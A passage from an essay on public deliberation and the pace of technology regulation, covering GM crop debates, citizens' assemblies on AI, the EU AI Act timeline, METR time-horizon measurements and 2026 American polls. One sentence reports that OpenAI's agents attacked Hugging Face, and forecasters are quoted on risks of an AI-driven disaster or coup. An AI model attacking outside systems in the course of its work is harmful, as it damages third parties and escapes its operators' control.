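| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (*Nature Nanotechnology*, 2009) found that the information hardly changed people's average opinion of nanotechnology but divided them according to their values. One of those values, individualism, also made people more likely to have heard of nanotechnology already, which helps to explain the poll result. People who already knew about it also worried less than others about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that.

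The effect was small. Individualists and communitarians started 0.08 points apart and ended 0.19 points apart, with their order reversed. The split between people who favoured hierarchy and those who favoured equality was not statistically significant by the usual standard. But Kahan and colleagues expected more division outside the laboratory, where people choose sources that suit them. They didn't think such division was inevitable, and hoped that better ways of presenting evidence would help people with different values agree on the facts.

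### What happens when people talk

People in the nanotechnology experiment read alone for a few minutes. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the subject in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again. They do not have to reach a joint conclusion. A citizens' jury or assembly is usually smaller, and its members write recommendations together.

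Some public deliberations have brought opponents closer. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) describes a long weekend in 2019 at which more than 500 American voters discussed immigration, health care and three other issues. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and became less hostile to each other. A control group that did not attend answered the same questions.

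In a similar American exercise in 2023, support for online voter registration rose from 45% to 65%, and support for automatic registration rose from 48% to 56%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform*, which summarises the organisers' press release. Online registration gained a clear majority, but people were almost as evenly divided on automatic registration as before, so opinions can change without moving towards agreement.

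These results are compatible with the nanotechnology experiment because the two kinds of study test different things. Kahan and colleagues isolated the effect of reading. A deliberative poll adds discussion, expert answers, a moderator and contact with people who hold other views, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. The questions also differ, and it may be easier to compromise on a voting procedure than to agree on how dangerous an unfamiliar material is. The Cambridge review board, which reached unanimity, had months to work and a specific decision to make.

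The main obstacle to settling a question through such events is that most people do not take part. A few hundred people may come to understand each other over a weekend, but the rest of the public has not read the briefing papers and may see no reason to defer to those who attended.

### "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003, Britain tried to reach far more people with "GM Nation?", a public debate about genetically modified (GM) crops. Farmers in other countries already grew these crops, but none had all the approvals needed for commercial growing in Britain. Trust was low after the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, which had changed how people viewed official advice on food. Campaigners had also destroyed some of the government's experimental GM crops.

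In 2001 an advisory commission recommended a public debate on GM farming, and ministers agreed to sponsor one alongside reviews of the science and the economics. The independent board that oversaw the debate had members from across the range of opinion. To keep officials from choosing the questions, the organisers first held nine workshops and used what they heard to design the debate. Eight of the workshops were with people who had taken no active part in the controversy.

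The debate lasted from 3 June to 18 July. Anyone could attend the open meetings, which included six large national and regional events, about 40 meetings typically hosted by local councils or other large organisations, and more than 600 smaller ones. Estimates of total attendance vary from 8,000 to 20,000. People could also fill in a form with 13 questions about their attitudes.

The organisers suspected that the open meetings would attract mainly committed people, so they recruited 77 others to reflect the wider population. They met in ten groups, spent two weeks researching the subject and keeping diaries, then met again. After the debate, interviewers also questioned a representative sample of the public, as Ipsos' *GM Food* describes.

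| Source of opinion | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback forms | About 36,500, open to anyone | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain; 2% accepted them in any circumstances |
| Closed discussion groups | 77, recruited to reflect the population | Uncertain at first, more worried after two weeks, but mostly not opposed unconditionally |
| National survey | 1,363, representative sample | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither |

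The figures from the forms come from *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, on the website of GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM food. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) reports that observers at the open meetings counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person. Some organisations had urged their members to attend. The 54% is therefore useless as an estimate of national opinion, though the meetings still had value because people with strong opinions are entitled to express them.

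The views of the 77 changed in two directions. After two weeks they were more willing to believe that GM technology could bring medical benefits and help developing countries. They also worried more about every risk commonly associated with it, and became more convinced that nobody knew enough about its long-term effects on health. They wanted further trials, firm regulation and proof of benefits to society before farmers grew the crops.

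This counts against the deficit model, because people became more cautious as they learned more. But the 77 had mostly read second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties, and few had checked them against the original work. They may have become more cautious because the evidence supported caution or because of the sources they chose. With so few people and no comparison group, we cannot tell which. The 77 and the experts may also both have been right, since the 77 were partly asking who would profit and whom they could trust, and scientific reviews seldom answer those questions.

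### Whether the government listened

On 9 March 2004 Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, told Parliament that the government would oppose growing GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU by the methods used in its large field trials, because the trials had raised concern about farmland wildlife. The government would agree in principle to one type of GM maize, with conditions that included growing it as in the trials.

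According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, the opposition's spokesman asked what the debate had been for if ministers could ignore the 90% of the public who he said opposed GM crops. He had no good evidence for that figure, since the national survey had found 36% opposed to GM food. Beckett replied that the commission had wanted ministers to learn about people's worries and questions, and had never intended a referendum. She also argued that most people wanted strict regulation, labelling and case-by-case approval.

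Her decision was closer to the views of the 77 than to those of people at the open meetings, but Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, found that the debate had little influence and that policy followed other concerns. They also criticised the organisers for being slow to define their aims. The board settled its objectives only around the time of the first workshop, and some, such as holding an "innovative" debate, were impossible to measure. GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003) reports that a parliamentary committee called the debate "an opportunity missed" and said it had too little money.

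Participants suspected all along that the government would ignore them, but they were still glad to have taken part. Such suspicion is a drawback of consulting people without promising them any influence. If Beckett had said at the start which decisions the debate could affect, people could have judged whether it was worth their time.

The approved maize was never grown commercially in Britain. On 31 March its maker, Bayer CropScience, dropped its plans and blamed the government's conditions for making the crop "economically non viable", according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004). People at the open meetings got much of what they wanted, although neither ministers nor the company had agreed with them.

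### Europe's long dispute over crops

Other European countries were no closer to agreement. By 2003 the EU had approved no new GM crops for about five years, and the United States was pressing it to start again. Approvals resumed in 2004, but many governments still objected. The countries could not resolve their disagreement, so in 2015 the EU let each member state ban GM cultivation on its own territory, and more than half soon did. As with the breeding material of cloned animals, trade weakened the effect of national choices, since European farmers fed imported GM crops to their livestock.

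Newer techniques such as CRISPR reopened the argument because they can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants came under the existing GM rules. National governments and the European Parliament spent years negotiating an alternative, and the Parliament approved it on 17 June 2026. According to *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (Brunton, 2026) and other legal summaries, the regulation entered into force on 16 July, but most of it will not apply for another two years.

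The new law divides gene-edited plants into two categories. The first covers plants whose genetic changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, and regulators will treat them much like ordinary crops. The second covers all other gene-edited plants, and ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* notes that member states may still ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

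The EU has therefore moved from regulating how breeders make a plant to regulating what the finished plant contains. Large seed companies had long argued for this change. As with food from cloned animals, the change does not address the concerns of people who object to the method. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that campaigners call it deregulation of GM crops by the back door.

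On the four tests, Europe had a binding rule for GM crops and farmers mostly complied with it, but people never agreed on the underlying question. The strict rule lasted more than twenty years for the older crops, partly because shops and consumers avoided GM food. But lawmakers relaxed it for some newer plants once breeders had a technique that looked more like ordinary breeding.

### Citizens' assemblies and polls on AI

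AI deliberations have mostly been much smaller than "GM Nation?". In November 2025, forty people met over two weekends in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers had invited 7,000 randomly chosen residents to fill in a survey. Of the 734 who did, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that these volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a university education and less likely to be on the political right. A weighted draw corrected the educational imbalance and part of the political one, but it could not include people who had not answered the survey.

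The forty participants spent the first day mostly learning about AI, then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, help for workers who have to change careers, labels for work made by people, and long-term funding for research. They also wanted limits on AI systems that make decisions without people, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". Some felt that AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up.

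The assembly's job was to find proposals that people with different views can support. Its size is a strong objection only when someone presents those proposals as the will of the people, since forty people are too few to estimate what a country thinks. A university research centre ran the assembly, and one of the proposals was more money for research. Nothing suggests that the centre steered participants towards it, and 57% of the people in the survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies. A sceptic could still reasonably ask for an organiser that had nothing to gain from the proposals.

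*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a US deliberative poll held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the country, 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed proposals from Colorado's law on AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a home. The control groups make the poll a stronger test of how deliberation changes opinion than the Swiss assembly, which was not an experiment. But the poll's subject was narrower, because participants considered how to govern systems already in use, which people can judge from experience, and did not discuss whether anyone should build much more powerful ones.

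### When companies ask the questions

A month later, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and other companies took part in a forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford's lab ran the forum with a sample of 503 people from the United States and India. Participants supported agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of letting them handle complex medical or financial ones, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). They became more open to independent agents if users had to give final approval. In both countries, participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred to tell it about their culture rather than let it guess from their location or language.

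These findings are useful to a product designer, but the forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thought companies should not release agents yet would have had trouble saying so in answer to either. Stanford's involvement makes manipulation by the companies less likely, but it does not widen the agenda. The companies were also releasing agents while they consulted people about them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, which announces a related round of international dialogues, concedes that deployment was already settling many of the questions in practice.

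Companies can recruit on a scale that few public bodies attempt. Two earlier forums on chatbots and agents involved 1,500 people in six countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, and more than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in a deliberative poll on the "metaverse", or shared virtual worlds. With this many participants, the complaint about small samples mostly no longer applies, but the sponsor still chooses the questions.

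Anthropic has come closer than most companies to putting the public's views directly into a product. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, then trained an experimental model on the result. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The exercise therefore had a small effect on the product, and the company chose which principle to use.

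### AI as a mediator

If deliberation is slow and expensive, AI might make it cheaper. In the best-known test, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain considered public policy questions in small groups.

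Each member first wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the draft with the widest predicted support. Members then criticised that draft, and the system revised it in response.

When members compared the system's statements with statements written by human mediators, they preferred the system's 56% of the time. Their own opinions also moved closer together on average. The preference was modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The exchange was also more limited than in an assembly, because members did not talk to each other or question experts, and the system did not check whether what they wrote was true. People may endorse a statement because it is vague. For example, "AI should benefit everyone" would easily win broad support, but no regulator could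 enforce it.

Others have since used AI mainly to handle large numbers of comments. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted online on each other's ideas for the city's future, and a Google team used language models to sort about 4,000 proposals and find points of agreement. This let far more people take part than could fit in a hall, but most of them only voted on short statements. Members of the Swiss assembly, in contrast, discussed AI without using it and said they valued the human contact.

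Using AI to mediate a dispute about AI also creates a conflict of interest, because the company that supplies the mediator may have a stake in the outcome. Participants cannot easily tell why the mediator chose one draft over another. Publishing all the drafts and the original opinions would let outsiders check for bias. Having people write the final recommendations would be safer still.

### Who has to answer

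The lack of a link to power is the hardest of the common criticisms of public deliberation to answer. Organisers can address others by recruiting more people and by including opponents on the board that chooses the questions, which can make the questions fairer. But none of the AI exercises of 2025 seems to have obliged a government or company to do anything, or to explain why it would not. Members of the Swiss assembly could only hope that their proposals would be well received.

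Some earlier deliberations did have such a link. In Cambridge, the city council had asked for the review board's advice. In Ireland, parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens that considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason, most of them with a limit on the stage of pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then studied the assembly's recommendations, and in a referendum in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly did not produce unanimity, and probably nothing could have. But it gave politicians a proposal to put to voters, and the referendum gave the result more authority than the assembly could have given it alone.

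Ireland may try the same approach for AI. Its parliamentary committee on AI has twice recommended a citizens' assembly on the subject, most recently in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a standing assembly, which would avoid designing a new one for each question. The Irish and British proposals are both still requests to governments.

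A government has good reason not to promise to obey an assembly, since voters cannot remove the assembly's members. But it could promise to respond publicly to each proposal by a fixed date, accepting or rejecting it and giving reasons. If British ministers had promised this in 2003, people who thought the debate was only for show could at least have checked whether they were right.

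## How long collective decisions take and how fast AI moves

Deliberation takes time even when a government has promised to act on the result. People in Ireland had argued about abortion for decades, and the referendum still came about a year after the citizens' assembly voted on the question. Whether a society can decide about AI in time depends on how long such decisions take and how fast the technology moves, and both are hard to measure.

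### From demonstration to binding rule

The table covers seven biotechnology questions. Each period starts with the first public evidence that the technique worked, in people where possible and otherwise in animals, plants or bacteria. For mitochondrial donation, it starts with a proposal instead. Each period ends with the first enforceable rule made specifically for the technique.

| Case | Start | Binding rule | Years | With other dates |
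|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973, bacteria copy an inserted gene | 1976, conditions on federal grants | 3 | 5 from Berg's first plan in 1971; no national law ever bound private firms |
| Heritable gene editing, US | 2012, CRISPR described as an editing tool | 2015, budget clause | 3 | Three years *before* the first edited births; Britain's bar came at least 15 years before CRISPR |
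| Human cloning, Britain | 1997, Dolly | 2001, Human Reproductive Cloning Act | Nearly 5 | Still no US federal ban after 29 years |
| Gene-edited crops, EU | 2012, CRISPR | 2026, new regulation | 14 | 6 if a 2018 court ruling counts; about 16 until most of the rules apply |
| Mitochondrial donation, Britain | 1995, proposal | 2015, regulations | 20 | Ten years *before* the detailed report of births |
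| IVF and embryo research, Britain | 1969, fertilised eggs develop in a dish | 1990, Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act | 21 | 12 from the first birth |
| Cloned farm animals, EU | 1997, Dolly | None | 29 so far | None at all if the general law on novel foods counts; 6 in Canada |

The choice of dates can change the answer by decades. Europe has gone 29 years without a special law on cloned farm animals, which can be cited as evidence that it is slow, but it already had a general rule on novel foods when *Nature* published the news about Dolly. An average of the seven cases would mean little, especially as people remember them because they were contentious, and officials probably settled many duller questions much faster.

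The three fastest rules either put conditions on grants that an agency already paid or blocked something that hardly anyone was ready to sell. Lawmakers usually took more than a decade when many people wanted a technique and the law had to set out who could use it and how. This pattern holds for most choices of dates. Most AI policy is of the slower kind. A ban on superintelligence would be closer to the ban on human cloning, since nobody is using superintelligence yet, but far more money is behind superintelligence than was behind cloning.

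Lawmakers were not working for most of those years. Britain appointed Warnock's committee 13 years after Edwards and Steptoe's first success with fertilised eggs, and the law followed eight years later. Cambridge, Massachusetts, finished in under eight months because its council began work as soon as the dispute reached it. Governments could therefore save a lot of time by starting earlier, without rushing the discussion.

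### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a broad AI law can take. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, according to their capabilities. Most of the dates here come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
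| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and the Commission can fine those providers |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit checks |
| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

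The EU needed about three years to agree on the text of its AI Act and about five to gain its main powers to enforce it. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information and inspect premises, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*. The law will take full effect after about seven years, if lawmakers don't change the dates again. The duties for uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days before then postponed them by sixteen months.

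The main reason was a shortage of technical standards, which set out in detail how companies can comply. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026. National governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The amendment sets fixed dates that apply even if the remaining standards are unfinished.

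AI changed while the EU was negotiating its AI law. The Commission's draft dated from the year before ChatGPT appeared, so national governments and the Parliament had to add the chapter on general-purpose models. If the EU had passed the draft within a year, the law would have had no chapter on the systems most people now mean by "AI".

### How METR measures progress

The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls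 as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person, so the horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for two hours. Two-hour tasks also vary in difficulty for the system, so it doesn't have an even chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

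*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

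### Three years at two speeds

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> over *t* months. The EU took about three years to get from a proposal to a published law. In that time, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold.

| Time taken to decide | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
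|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| 3 years | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| 5 years | 380-fold | 32,768-fold |

Suppose a bill takes three years to become law, and when parliament receives it, the best AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour. If the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months, the best system will be able to do tasks of about 35 hours, nearly a working week, when the bill becomes law. If it doubles every four months, that length will be about three months of full-time work. At the faster rate, task length would grow 23-fold if the bill took 18 months, instead of 512-fold over three years, so shorter procedures could matter a great deal.

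These figures describe the length of tasks, so they do not mean that AI would become 512 times as dangerous or replace 512 times as many workers. METR cautions that its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people it times are also new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so an experienced employee might need much less time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the horizons themselves differed widely.

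Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If he is right, the rapid rise in time horizons between GPT-4 and o1 overstated AI's progress in that period, and the later rise to 12 hours was a bigger advance than the usual chart suggests.

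The newest estimates are also the least certain. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the system solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the version of the test it released in January had measured human times, and the rest had estimated ones (METR, 2026).

### Tidy tests and untidy work

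In November 2026 METR published results from a harder set of tests. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

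Company records suggest that AI agents perform much worse on ordinary research work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

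A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with METR's estimate of 12 hours for a model released eight months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI's ability to do real research, and that the gap between forecast and reality is growing. He is probably right about the size of the gap, since most work is less tidy than METR's tasks. But in OpenAI's figures, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months and the rate on longer tasks rose even faster, so they don't show that progress is slow.

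The research organisation Epoch AI measures the same models with an index that combines the results of many tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. The top score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the pace had nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Both analyses show faster progress than before, but neither shows the continual doubling on METR's chart. Nobody knows how many points would separate a useful assistant from a dangerous one, so a parliament cannot use the index to work out how long it has to decide.

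### Forecasts that differ by decades

Forecasters disagree about AI partly because they are predicting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares the main forecasting methods. Prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly pointed to AGI in the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Both dates were earlier than in a survey one year before, the first by 13 years and the second by 48.

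Some forecasts became much more urgent in November 2026, after METR reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months. Most people who worry about such risks thought they were a few years away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thought some people were overreacting. He argued that a plan should work whether the change comes in 2027 or later.

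Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits a forecast that METR's time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. A few weeks into that year, METR reported a horizon of about 12 hours. Naam's evidence suggests that people who used METR's chart to predict the automation of research expected too much.

The trend may not last. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. This figure is the product of three annual factors: cheaper hardware (1.5), more investment (2.5) and more efficient methods (3). Investment cannot grow 2.5-fold every year forever, because companies would eventually run out of money. If each further gain in ability also needs many times more computing power, even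 tenfold growth might produce only steady progress. Growth in finite systems usually levels off, but AI that improves AI research could speed it up first, and Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when the limits would take effect.

This uncertainty makes it hard to write a law around what AI cannot do. Karnofsky (2025) points out in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI used to have fairly clear limits, such as being unable to recognise objects in a picture, and no longer does. The difficulty he describes for legislators is essentially the Collingridge dilemma.

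### Adoption is slower

Firms are adopting AI much more slowly than its test results are improving. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, half of firms would be using AI by early 2031. Adoption often speeds up in the middle, so this could happen sooner, but adoption is still growing far more slowly than if it doubled every few months.

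Individuals have adopted AI faster than organizations, and ChatGPT has passed a billion weekly users. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot in a minute, but a hospital that wants to use one for patients' records has to check it, protect the data, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. That figure doesn't show how much people depend on AI, since it counts a person who asks for a recipe once a week the same as a programmer who uses it all day.

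In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. Newer technologies spread faster, and AI can reach most users without new railways or telephone lines, so 45 years is a poor forecast for AI. Reorganising work around AI will probably be slower than getting it to users, just as factories took decades to make good use of electricity.

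Slow adoption gives governments time to deal with problems that grow with use. A ministry can watch how AI affects the first schools that use it, or which workers lose their jobs, and change its policy before most schools and firms adopt AI. Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach for the workforce, where policy can respond to observed changes in the labour market. For safety and security, they want governments to respond to what AI systems can do.

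Slow adoption doesn't give society time to prepare for misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because a criminal can use a new model on the day of its release. Nor does it give time to prepare for dangers that arise inside a company before release. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that METR's investigators saw test scores for three Anthropic models that were more capable than any public model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic trained them between July and October 2026. A citizens' assembly that met that autumn could have tried every chatbot on the market without learning what Anthropic's own researchers were using.

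### Deciding faster

The easiest way to save time is to give decision-makers evidence sooner. The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries support, began as an annual publication. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in October 2025 that they had started publishing updates between editions because a yearly report could not keep up. Such updates can save time without weakening public consent, but only if somebody is ready to act on them.

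Emergency laws are the fastest way to act, at least when almost everyone agrees, as with Britain's ban on cloning babies. Elected members voted on that ban, but people would have much less say if a minister used emergency powers to halt an AI company's work without a vote. An expiry date would limit this problem if parliament had to vote to renew the measure. Without an expiry date, a temporary measure can last for decades, as American restrictions on funding fetal research did.

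Delegating decisions to a regulator takes longer to set up but can save time repeatedly. Britain's fertility regulator approved gene editing in embryo research in under six months, using a law that was 25 years old. Voters had agreed to that arrangement only indirectly, through the parliament that created it, and most had probably never heard of the regulator. Legislators can reduce this problem by keeping the biggest changes for themselves to decide, as they did with the 14-day limit. But delegation does not guarantee speed. The EU delegated its technical standards for AI, and waiting for them is one reason the duties for high-risk systems are late.

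A third way is for legislators to agree in advance on triggers, measurable events that bring a rule into force or start a review. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans if AI completes software projects of several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The public could debate the response calmly beforehand, and officials would not need to start drafting a law in the middle of a crisis.

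Anthropic has already promised to take specific security and monitoring measures by the time AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it had not reached that point. METR later estimated the company's speed-up at 1.9-fold, with a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

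If a law had used the same threshold, lawyers could have argued either way, because the best estimate is just below two but nobody could rule out a figure above two. A workable trigger therefore has to state who measures, and whether the rule applies when the threshold has probably been crossed or as soon as an evaluator cannot rule out that it has. The evidence also has to be available to outsiders, and Anthropic's redactions kept them from checking METR's number. A trigger that depends on redacted evidence would transfer part of the decision from voters to a company and the evaluators it gives access to.

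Triggers also require people to consent to a response before they know the circumstances. A voter might support a pause in the abstract but oppose one that would delay a promising cancer drug. One compromise is a short automatic pause, during which parliament must vote on whether to extend it. The response would still be fast, and members would know what had triggered it when they voted.

### When opposition slows AI

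Comparing the two speeds can be misleading, because political decisions also affect how fast AI moves. People who oppose data centres can delay the supply of computing power, and regulators can make companies test a model for longer before release. Even the prospect of stricter rules can make investors more cautious. Mowshowitz says he would forecast longer timelines if companies or governments agreed to limit progress.

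A serious incident can have a similar effect inside a company. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that it rose faster after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Some of the increase came from new hires, and some came from researchers who moved from other work.

In the worked example, slowing AI and speeding up politics have the same effect on growth before a decision. If opposition lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight, growth over the three-year process would be 23-fold instead of 512-fold. Growth would also be 23-fold if the doubling time stayed at four months but parliament cut the process to 18 months.

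Societies would still be unwise to rely on a backlash to give them time to decide. Opposition usually grows after people have seen a harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. It is also strongest against things people can see, such as a data centre near their homes or a chatbot in their child's school. Opponents kept most GM crops out of European fields, but farmers elsewhere kept planting them. Similarly, opponents of AI could slow its adoption in one country while companies kept training stronger models in another.

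## Public opinion and political decisions on AI in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In November, voters in dozens of American communities restricted data centres, and the Democrats, many of whom had promised to regulate AI, won both houses of Congress. In December there was still no federal law limiting the most advanced systems. People were clearly worried, but it is less clear that they agreed on any specific legislation.

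### What Americans told pollsters

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76% versus 54%). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

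Someone can think AI is developing too fast without supporting any particular law. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, came closer to measuring what people wanted. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that people generally preferred to slow it down. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

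The two polls seem to conflict on China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults rated competition with China as a highly important aim of AI policy, well behind human control. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, because a person can agree that America should stay ahead and still rank that below other aims. But America can slow its AI development and stay ahead of China only if China slows down too or the American lead is big enough to lose some of it. Neither result shows which aim people would drop if they could not have both.

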